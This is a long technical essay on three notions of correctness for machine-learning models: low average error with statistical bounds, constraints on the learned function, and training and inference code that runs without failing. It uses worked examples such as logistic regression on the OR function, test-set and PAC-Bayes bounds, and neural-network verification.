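# What it means for a machine-learning system to be correct: average error, constraints on the function, and programs that do not crash

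## Three definitions of a correct model, and one example on which they disagree

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To filter spam without it, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as rejecting any message about lottery winnings. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects messages that people have already sorted and runs a procedure that searches for a rule that sorts them the same way. That rule is the model, a function f that takes an input x (a message, or a few numbers describing it) and returns an output (a verdict, or a probability of spam).

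Two programs are used with this function. The first, the training code, reads the examples and produces the model. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) calls it the learning program and lists it, along with the data and the underlying software library, as a place where bugs may occur. The second, the inference program, holds the finished model and computes f(x) whenever a new message arrives. The inference program can be faulty even if the model is good, and training code without bugs can still produce a bad model.

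*Varieties of Correctness* (Turner, 2018) gives the usual account, that software is incorrect when it does not conform to its specification. A specification states what the system must do and is fixed independently of the system. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a system against a stated requirement, such as a trial run on fresh messages or a program that checks a mathematical proof. People disagree about whether a learned model has a full specification, but they do hold learned models to stated requirements, which come in three quite different kinds.

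### The definitions in one notation

Let y be the right output for x, and let D be the data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which pairs (x, y) occur in use. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores a single output, with zero for a perfect answer and larger numbers for worse ones. The risk of f is its average loss over pairs drawn from D.

A model is correct in the average-error sense if risk(f) ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues define a model's correctness as one minus this risk, which is the probability that its label matches the true label on future data. Because future data isn't available, developers estimate this probability from examples they kept out of training.

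Constraint correctness requires that f ∈ C, where C is a set of functions. C might contain only the functions that agree with some reference function on every input, or only those whose output never falls when a certain input rises. Local robustness is another such constraint. It requires every input within a distance δ of a given x to receive (nearly) the same output as x. The definition does not involve the distribution D, so a single exception in the stated domain puts f outside C, however rare that input is. This differs sharply from average error, and *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a matching difference in working habits. In traditional software engineering, a single input-output pair that violates the specification is a bug, whereas people who train models expect occasional wrong predictions and may be content with 99% accuracy, or with 30% on a hard problem.

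Run-time correctness is a property of the program P, not of the function f. P is correct in this sense if no execution, on any input P may receive, reaches an error state, meaning a crash, an undefined value or an infinite loop. This definition also depends on set membership. *Finding Likely Errors with Bayesian Specifications* (2017) summarises the traditional view, in which a specification is a set of program behaviours and each behaviour is either inside or outside it. The requirement is weak, since a spam filter that answers "not spam" to everything will never crash. Functional correctness is stronger because it requires every execution to return the output its specification prescribes.

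### Logistic regression on the OR function

*What is Correctness for Statistical Software?* is a blog post by White, a developer of data tools for the programming language Julia. It describes a toy spam problem that he and Drew Conway used to teach logistic regression in a webcast. Each message has two yes/no features, whether it mentions Viagra and whether it mentions Nigeria, and it is spam if it mentions either. This is the OR function. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the input (0,0) has label 0, and (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) have label 1.

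Logistic regression computes a score z by adding a constant, the intercept, to the sum of each feature times its weight. It then turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive score gives a probability close to 1. Training looks for the intercept and weights with the lowest log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. Statisticians call the coefficients with the lowest loss the maximum-likelihood estimate.

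Now set the intercept to −t and both weights to 2t, for some positive number t. The score is −t at (0,0), t at (1,0) and at (0,1), and 3t at (1,1). All four points fall on the right side of zero. A point whose score lies on the right side by a margin m costs log(1 + e^(−m)), so the mean log loss over the four points is

(3·log(1 + e^(−t)) + log(1 + e^(−3t))) / 4.

This comes to about 0.0050 at t = 5 and about 0.000034 at t = 10. It approaches zero as t grows but never reaches it, because finite coefficients always give a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and any such probability adds some loss. There is therefore no best-fitting model, since a large enough t does better than any given choice of coefficients.

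Other datasets have the same problem as OR. Statisticians call data completely separated when some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate Albert and Anderson's theorem that the estimate exists in logistic regression if and only if the data points overlap, meaning that every linear rule classifies at least one point correctly and at least one incorrectly. Small samples may be separated by chance. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic/probit regression* gives a small table as an example and notes that a larger sample would probably have broken the pattern. Large datasets can also produce infinite estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports them in a probit regression,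 a close relative of logistic regression, with 37 features and about 5.5 million observations.

R, the language that White and Conway used, returned finite coefficients even though the coefficients it should compute do not exist, along with the warning "fitted probabilities numerically 0 or 1 occurred". The coefficients are finite because R's fitting routine improves its guess step by step and stops after a limited number of steps. In *Regression and Other Stories*, Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020) found the same behaviour in real data when they used pre-election polls to predict Republican votes for president from sex, ethnicity and income. In the 1964 poll, none of the 87 African American respondents preferred the Republican candidate, and R gave the coefficient for black voters as −16.83 with a standard error of 420.40. The same coefficient was −1.03 for 1960 and −3.53 for 1968. They call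 the 1964 figure essentially meaningless, since it depends on how long the routine runs before stopping.

### The verdicts

If the four points are equally likely, the OR model's risk is the mean log loss above. For any tolerance greater than zero, some t passes, but no t passes when the tolerance is exactly zero. If the loss instead counts only the final label, with a cut-off of one half, every positive t has a risk of zero. R's fit also does well here, since White reports predictions almost indistinguishable from 0 and 1.

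Whether a model meets the constraint definition of correctness depends on how the set C is defined. If C contains the functions that label all four points correctly, every positive t gives a function in C. If C contains the best-fitting logistic functions, it is empty, so R's answer fails, as would any other answer a program could return.

Another constraint applies between the four points. Suppose that each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 (for example, a detector's confidence that a misspelt word is "Viagra"), and that moving one feature by 0.1 must not shift the predicted probability by more than 0.3. The curve is steepest where the score is zero. When the second feature is 0, the score is zero with the first at 0.5, so the largest shift comes from moving the first from 0.45 to 0.55. That shift is 0.24 at t = 5 and 0.46 at t = 10, so raising t from 5 to 10 lowers the risk but violates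 the constraint.

Run-time correctness depends on the code and on how computers store numbers. The usual format, double precision, keeps about 16 significant digits, so the computed probability rounds to exactly 1 once a score exceeds about 36.7. For a point with the label 1, a naive program that uses the textbook formula for the log loss, −(y·log p + (1−y)·log(1−p)), then multiplies 0 by log 0. In most numerical software log 0 is minus infinity, and zero times infinity is undefined. This happens at about t = 37 for the points (1,0) and (0,1), which have the score t, but at about t = 12.3 for the point (1,1), which has the score 3t. A single undefined term makes the whole average undefined.

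| t | Mean log loss (limit 0.01) | Largest shift (limit 0.3) | Naive program's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.096: fails | 0.10: passes | a number: passes |
| 5 | 0.0050: passes | 0.24: passes | a number: passes |
| 10 | 0.000034: passes | 0.46: fails | a number: passes |
| 13 | 0.0000017: passes | 0.57: fails | undefined: fails |

The limits in the table are arbitrary, and different limits would move the boundaries. But the verdicts can disagree without any contrivance, because raising t lowers the loss, makes the function steeper and brings the arithmetic closer to the edge of its numeric range.

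The undefined value in the last row comes from the training code. The inference program for the same model computes a probability at t = 13 without difficulty. A programmer can repair the training code without changing the function, for instance by computing log(1 + e^(−m)) directly from the margin. According to its *BCELoss* documentation, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, instead replaces any logarithm below −100 with −100, so that zero times infinity becomes zero times −100, which is 0. At t = 40 this clamped formula, in double precision, gives a mean loss of exactly 0 for the OR data, which no model of this kind can attain. The true value is about 3 × 10^(−18). The discrepancy doesn't matter for nearly any practical purpose, but it shows that even a four-line calculation can run without fault and still return the wrong number.

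### Correct or useful

White used the example to distinguish usefulness from correctness. He argued that R's fit is useful to anyone who wants reasonably good predictions on the training data, but not correct for anyone who wants software "to either produce mathematically correct answers or to die trying". Such a user would prefer an error that nobody can ignore. In the terms above, White uses "useful" to mean low average error and "correct" to mean functional correctness of the training code against the specification that it return the best-fitting coefficients or stop. R may well meet a different specification, which requires the code only to iterate up to a limit, return what it has and warn the user.

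White thought the accidental early stopping was desirable because it keeps the coefficients finite, and nobody with a practical interest in modelling wants infinite ones. People who train neural networks sometimes stop early on purpose for a similar reason. White conceded that quantities like the standard errors then have no coherent interpretation. The 1964 poll suggests a further limit to his defence. A model that gives black voters practically no chance of voting Republican fits the 87 black respondents perfectly, yet Gelman and colleagues do not believe that the probability was zero in the population. Good predictions on the training data are therefore weaker evidence of usefulness than White's example suggests, because the four training points in the OR problem are the only possible inputs. Gelman and colleagues prefer to add a weak prior assumption about the plausible size of coefficients,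 which brings the 1964 estimate back to a sensible size and barely changes the estimates for other years.

White did not think better code alone would settle such matters. In the abstract of a talk on data analysis, White wrote that one often cannot tell whether data are correct without knowing how people collected them. One might need to know, for example, that the logging code corrupts a few records.

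Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the regression book, draws the contrast between programs and models more bluntly in a short blog post, *Correctness* (2020). He writes that a computer program can be completely correct, correct except in some edge cases, approximately correct, or flat-out wrong. A statistical model, he says, can be a little wrong or a lot wrong, but "except in some rare cases, it can't be correct". He adds that an iterative computation will almost never completely converge, which is what happened in R with OR.

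The first commenter objected that a program is completely correct when it matches its specification, not when it matches pure mathematics. The commenter's example was a computer that adds 10^(−20) to 1 and gets 1, which is only rounding. Gelman replied that by "correct" he had meant doing what we want it to do, and gave a sorting algorithm as his example. We can say completely what we want from a sort, but a statistical model of voters is a simplified claim about them and will be false in some respect however carefully anyone programs it. The same system can have training code that does exactly what its author intended and a model that is somewhat wrong.

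### Traditions, not professions

It is tempting to give each definition to a profession: average error to statisticians, constraints on functions to mathematicians, programs that do not crash to software engineers. As a record of where the ideas grew up this is fair enough, and the instincts behind it are real. *AI for software engineering* (2025) explains why an engineer may distrust components that are only probably right: if each of a thousand modules is correct with probability 99.9%, the whole is correct with probability of only about 37%. (The sum assumes that the modules fail independently and that one failure spoils everything, which is pessimistic for many systems.)

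The division does not describe people well. Zhang and colleagues are software-testing researchers, and they define correctness as a probability. Mary Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told her field to aim for "sufficient correctness" in a keynote at FSE 2026, a software engineering conference. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that the confidence an application needs should rise with the consequences of failure and the degree of automation, and that perfection is often not worth what it takes to achieve. People also cross the division in the other direction. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) proposes that people who build learning systems should write machine-checkable proofs about their code, because implementation errors are hard to distinguish from the other reasons a model may do badly. Candès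 and Sur proved a theorem about when separation occurs, then checked it against simulated data, using 50 data sets of 4,000 points for each setting.

An engineer may need several of these standards in one document. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a component that detects "No Entry" signs from a taxiing aircraft. Pai first calls a model correct when it gives the required response to every input, which is a constraint. He then defines its probability of failure as the long-run frequency of wrong responses, which is an average error, and works from a safety target of 2 × 10^(−4) per flight for missed signs. He also notes that existing assurance guidelines for aviation software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process to find and remove errors.

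## Correctness as low average error

A model's risk is its average error over the distribution D, but developers have only a sample from D. To call a model correct in the average-error sense, they need a bound on how much its average error on the sample can differ from its risk. Statistical learning theory provides such bounds.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Most training is empirical risk minimisation. The programmer fixes a class H of candidate functions, and the training code searches for the candidate with the lowest average loss on the m training examples, called its empirical risk. Maximum-likelihood fitting in the OR example did this with logistic functions as the candidates and log loss as the loss. Low empirical risk alone proves little, because a function can achieve zero empirical risk by memorising the examples.

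In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning that rules this out. A training procedure learns the class H if, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size m large enough that the procedure has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a model with risk at most ε. This must hold for every distribution of inputs and every function in H that could supply the true labels. Valiant also required the procedure to finish in a reasonable time. This is usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning, where "approximately" refers to ε, the error rate the user will accept, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that an unrepresentative training sample leads the procedure to return a worse model. A larger sample shrinks δ but never brings it to zero, since 10,000 random draws could in principle all be the same message.

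For a finite class, the required sample size takes a few lines to derive. Suppose one candidate gives the right label everywhere, so that the training code can always find a candidate with no training errors. Now consider a bad candidate, one with risk above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad candidate survives is at most the sum of these chances, |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of candidates. Keeping that below δ requires

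m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A larger version of the OR filter rejects any message containing a word on a blacklist, which the training code selects from 1,000 words. There are 2^1000 possible blacklists, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 693. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, about 69,600 messages are enough.

The derivation relies on independence when it multiplies m probabilities together. If 70,000 messages are 700 distinct messages that spammers sent a hundred times each, the exponent should be 700, and the formula gives an ε of about 99%.

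### The held-out test bound

Testing a model on fresh examples does not require counting the candidate models or assuming that one of them is perfect. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), a paper on a rival method, describes test-set bounds as the de facto standard for larger datasets. The tester takes a finished model, draws n independent examples from D that played no part in training, and counts the errors. The model errs on each example with some unknown probability p, which is its risk under a loss that counts mistakes. The number of errors therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

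If a model's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors on n independent test examples is (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.03%, and lower when p is larger. A tester who sees no errors therefore rules out larger values of p and reports an upper bound of 0.03%. For other sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. The 95% confidence level describes the method. In the long run, at most 5% of testers who use it will report a bound below the true error rate.

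If the model makes 100 errors, the simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that the risk exceeds the observed error rate by more than t to e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

which is 1.2 percentage points here, so the upper bound is 2.2%. The exact calculation searches for the largest p at which 100 or fewer errors would still have a 5% chance, and finds about 1.2%.

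| Errors in 10,000 | Hoeffding's upper bound | Exact binomial upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 11.2% | 10.5% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for good models because it allows for the largest test-score fluctuations any model could have. A test score fluctuates about five times as much when the error rate is 50% as when it is 1%. But the inequality works for any loss with a known range, not only for error counts.

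Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises the bound for a clean test only from 0.03% to 0.14%. Lowering ε increases the amount of testing needed much more than lowering δ does. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets the target Pai used for missed "No Entry" signs, 2 × 10^(−4) per flight, would take about 15,000 independent flights without a miss, or about 23,700 with one miss.

### The terms of the contract

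*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes held-out validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. The contract applies only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the data the model receives in use, so it no longer covers a spam filter if spammers change their wording after the test.

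The tester must also choose the model before looking at the test results. Suppose a team compares 1,000 models, each with a true risk of exactly 1%, on the same 10,000 examples, and the models' mistakes are independent. The model with the fewest errors will typically make around 70. The exact method then gives an upper bound of 0.85%, which is below the true risk. If the team chose the 1,000 candidates beforehand, it can correct for this by dividing δ by 1,000, which raises the bound to about 1.1%. The correction is harder when developers look at the score, change the model and test again, because the candidates then depend on the test data. The simplest solution is to use a fresh test set.

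Both conditions arise in safety engineering. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using error bounds for a learned component to calculate the whole system's hazard rate. In their procedure, engineers train a model, estimate its errors and a bound, and collect more data if the bound is too high. Kaindl and Kramer recommend adding edge cases at that stage but warn that the training and test distributions may then no longer match. Repeating the loop against one test set would also be a form of selection, so each round needs either new test data or a smaller share of δ.

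Even when every condition holds, the tester learns only an average. A risk of 1% may mean that errors are spread across all kinds of messages, or that the model is always wrong about one kind that makes up 1% of the traffic. Counting errors also gives a lost newsletter the same weight as a lost job offer. A developer can choose a loss that gives serious mistakes more weight, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the loss has an upper bound. Log loss has none, so one very rare message, absent from the test set, could dominate the true average.

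### Guarantees from the training data, and what they certify for language models

Holding examples back leaves fewer to learn from, and *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this can harm learning when the dataset is small. An alternative is to use the training examples both to fit the model and to bound its risk. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) calls the resulting bounds train-set bounds and describes the Occam's razor bound as the first and tightest of them.

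Before seeing any data, the theorist gives each candidate h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Each candidate gets the share δ·P(h) of the permitted failure probability, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each with its own share. Adding up the failures shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

risk(h) ≤ empirical risk(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

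where Δ is the range of the loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give this as one of the simplest generalisation bounds. Because it covers all candidates at once, the training code may choose any of them by any method. A common choice of weight is 2^(−C) for a model that takes C bits to describe, so that shorter descriptions earn tighter bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to probability distributions over functions.

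A large language model with four billion parameters at four bits each takes 16 billion bits to describe, so bringing the penalty down to 10 percentage points would require over 500 billion independent examples. With fewer, the bound may be vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Recent work avoids this problem by finding much shorter descriptions or sharper inequalities.

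In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took the first route. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model of about four billion parameters, and trained it further on problems with checkable answers. They treated the original model as given, so they needed to describe only the update. They first trained a "teacher" with a conventional large update, then trained a "student" to imitate it using a far smaller update, and rounded the student's adjustable parameters to five levels. The length of the search does not matter, since only the student's description enters the formula. In three of the four domains the penalty was 7–8%, which by the formula corresponds to an update of less than a kilobyte.

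At δ = 5%, the accuracy Zhu and colleagues could guarantee in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 9–51% above the original model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the student's. The guarantee covers the student's average accuracy on new problems from the training distribution, but not the accuracy of the teacher. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guarantee also requires the prior weights to be independent of the data that produce the certificate (*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, 2025). Zhu and colleagues drew many of their problems from public collections, and the guarantee would not strictly hold if the original model had seen those problems in training.

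Finzi and colleagues studied the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They used the Pythia family of open models and an inequality that takes advantage of how little the loss varies from token to token. In their example, the average loss on the training text is about 2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and the bound adds about 1.8. The total, 3.8 nats, corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to about 7 tokens, and random guessing to 50,000. The bound is informative, though far from tight, and it improves as models grow.

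The guarantee concerns what would happen if each next token were drawn again after the same preceding text, so it does not extend to whole new documents. It also applies to a version of the model with rounded parameters and slightly smoothed predictions. Smoothing mixes in a little random guessing, which gives log loss the upper limit it otherwise lacks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) criticizes earlier work for bounding the error of modified models, including a 2-bit version of LLaMA 2 whose bound need not hold for the original. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that tighten with model size on both image and text data, but again for a student that learned from another model.

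Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, left the language model unaltered and based their bound on how many internal features it uses, as identified by a second network. In their tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound fell below the loss from random guessing with as few as about 50,000 evaluation samples. Gemma-2B is much larger than GPT-2 Small, but identifying the features it uses took considerably fewer samples. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. For a loss with a range of 20 bits and 50,000 independent test sequences, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 0.11 bits to the measured average. They aim to explain generalisation through the model's internal structure, which a plain test cannot do.

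A test on 4,096 fresh problems would likewise certify the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' student to within about 2 percentage points, against the 6–11% they obtained from training data. *Some theoretical improvements* also finds the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary test split. Training-data bounds may not beat a held-out test even when labelled examples are scarce, which is when they look most attractive. In small synthetic classification problems with a single input, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* found that PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with the Chernoff test-set bound but not with the tighter, exact binomial bound. For anyone who has a few thousand spare examples and only wants to know whether a finished model has a low average error, a held-out test remains the better choice.

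### Equal test error, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues argued that a good test score leaves too much about a model undetermined. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Which model it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

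In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

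Underspecification differs from learning a misleading cue that also appears in the test data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every copy of such a model should fail in much the same way on images without the ink, whereas copies of an underspecified model fail differently from one another.

The effect varies in size. For pixelated images, the 56-point fall in average accuracy matters far more than the differences between copies. On ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings, the copies' accuracy spread only about twice as widely as on the ordinary test set. The medical results are more worrying, though less precise. Ten versions of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test set. A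 similar study of skin conditions found large variation for two skin types, but the variation seemed larger than sampling noise for only one of them.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger effect in a recent speech-recognition model. They adapted the model six times on 460 hours of recorded English, each time with a different random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the original source had the highest. The error rate for Black speakers, the group for whom the model performed worst, varied by up to 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single version was 1.76 points wide.

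That interval correctly measures the uncertainty from testing one finished model on a limited sample, which is all a held-out bound covers. Retraining with another seed produces a different model, and the interval does not apply to it. Ginjala and colleagues want fairness comparisons to report the variation between seeds as well, though they note that their own estimate is based on six runs of one family of models.

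Defenders of held-out testing can reply that D'Amour and colleagues changed the distribution, and a held-out test only estimates error on the distribution it was drawn from. A developer who expects pixelated images can collect labelled ones and test on them. Zhu and colleagues make this point about their own bounds: if the developer chose the model without using the new sample, the penalty for the model's description length disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains. D'Amour and colleagues likewise recommend stress tests aimed at particular requirements. More data can also help. When Ginjala and colleagues moved to 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered more than their main design choice on 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

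These replies answer the objection only for changes that somebody has foreseen. Under an unforeseen change, two models with identical certificates may behave very differently, and we cannot tell from the ordinary test score which is the better choice.

### Average coverage and the individual patient

The other objection applies even when the distribution stays the same. Some systems return a range instead of a single answer, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg", and the corresponding requirement is that the range contains the true value, say, 95% of the time. Split conformal prediction achieves this with any model. The developer sets aside 999 patients, records the size of the model's error for each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 950th smallest error. If the new patient comes from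 the same distribution, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the first 950 with probability 95%.

This is marginal coverage, an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a method could meet it and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the total, 99% coverage for everyone else keeps the average above 95%. A patient would want conditional coverage, which is 95% for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

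No useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. When no exact combination of features has positive probability, any method with this guarantee must return ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The sample will almost surely contain nobody with exactly the new patient's features, and unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the data cannot rule out very different outcomes for patients with exactly those features.

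Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its patients. Their main theorem shows that, for continuous features, no method can meet the requirement with essentially narrower ranges on average than this crude one. The requirement applies even to groups that nobody would think of naming, such as a scattered collection of exactly those patients whose ranges are wrong. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility as a fundamental limit and surveys ways of relaxing the goal or adding assumptions.

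One response is to name the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues give a version of split conformal prediction that computes a separate cut-off for each group and uses the largest one that applies to the patient. It guarantees coverage in every named group above the size limit, and its ranges stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple enough relative to the sample. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a similar idea to predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the messages it rates as 70% likely to be spam are spam. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. The algorithm finds a group in which a predicted value differs too much from the observed frequency, corrects the predictions there, and repeats. Each correction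 lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

Conformal risk control, from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2022, accounts for how bad the failures are. Instead of counting how often the range misses the truth, it measures any bounded loss that cannot rise as the answer becomes more cautious, such as the fraction of a tumour that an outline leaves out. The developer enlarges the outlines until the average loss on the calibration patients is slightly below the target. With 1,000 patients, a loss between 0 and 1 and a target of 5%, that average must be at most 4.905%. The expected loss for a new patient is then at most 5%, but this is an average over all patients, so the loss may be much higher for one group.

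Guarantees for named groups narrow the gap between the average and the individual, but they require more data. If 10,000 test examples are divided into 100 equal groups and the system makes no errors on one group, its error rate for that group is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. For all 100 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 7%. If a group has only one test example, a correct answer shows only that the error rate for that group is at most 95%, again with 95% confidence.

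## Correctness as a constraint on the whole function

A held-out test cannot show that a model satisfies a constraint across its whole stated domain, because the domain usually contains infinitely many inputs and the test covers only some of them. The evidence has to come from the model's structure instead.

Most constraints describe only part of what a user wants. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. It is much easier to require that a small change to the picture does not change the label. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of such requirements: for every input x that satisfies a precondition P, the output f(x) must satisfy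 a postcondition Q. A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If a constraint compares two inputs, P applies to pairs of inputs and Q to pairs of outputs.

### The main kinds of constraint

| Kind | Condition on every stated input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | A predicted voltage stays within the equipment's limits |
| Monotonicity | If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | Widening a database query never lowers the estimated number of matches |
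| Lipschitz limit | The output changes by at most L times the change in input | A controller never reacts violently to a small change in a sensor reading |
| Symmetry | Reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged | The estimated weight of a shipment does not depend on the packing list's order |
| Conservation law | Predicted quantities balance | Power flowing into a junction equals power flowing out |
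| Local robustness | Inputs near a given x̂ receive nearly the same output as x̂ | Faint noise does not change the label of a photograph |
| Domain rule | In situation P, the output satisfies Q | A collision-avoidance system never reports "clear" when an aircraft is approaching head-on |

A Lipschitz limit of L = 3 on each feature would guarantee that the OR model satisfies the earlier rule that moving one feature by 0.1 must not shift the probability by more than 0.3.

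Bollig defines two common versions of symmetry for reorderings. A function is permutation invariant if reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged. It is permutation equivariant if reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, as should happen when a model assigns one score to each item in a list.

Local robustness has attracted the most research, beginning with the discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 that changes too small to see could make accurate image classifiers give wrong labels. For a given input x̂, a radius r and a tolerance s, a model f is locally robust at x̂ if

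for every x, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ r implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ s.

The double bars denote distance. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any one pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 means every value can change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For a classifier, the second condition is usually that the predicted label stays the same.

The robustness constraint is local because it cannot usefully hold everywhere. If every pair of inputs within distance r of each other had to receive the same label, only a classifier that gives every image the same label would satisfy the constraint, because any image can be changed into any other in steps shorter than r. Researchers therefore check robustness around chosen points, or allow exceptions near the boundary between classes. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a recent version of the constraint that permits the label to change only where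 the model's confidence is low.

The best-known domain rules come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small neural networks receive five measurements as input, including the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angles and the speeds. Each network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The engineers who designed the system specified properties that the networks should have. Property 3, for example, rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The formal version defines "directly ahead" and "moving towards" as ranges for the five measurements.

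### Building it in, penalising violations, or proving it afterwards

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which returns its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

One way to enforce a constraint is to choose an architecture that cannot violate it. If the output must lie in [a, b], a final step can clip it to that range. If a network applies the same function to every item in a list and adds up the results, the order of the list cannot affect the output. A model of power flows can predict all but one flow and compute the last so that the flows balance. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is monotonic, so raising an input never lowers the output. Apart from rounding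 error, these guarantees hold whatever the training data contain.

An architecture may also exclude functions that satisfy the constraint. A ReLU network with non-negative weights always computes a convex function, so its slope never decreases as an input grows. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. It is monotone, but no such network can represent it because its slope falls from 1 to 0. A designer would need a more flexible monotone architecture to represent it.

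Another method keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model violates the constraint. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, describes this translation of a specification into a loss as the weakest form of property-based training. She argues that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the definition of robustness covers points outside the dataset. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and then trains on the result. But training checks only finitely many points, so the function may still violate the constraint between them.

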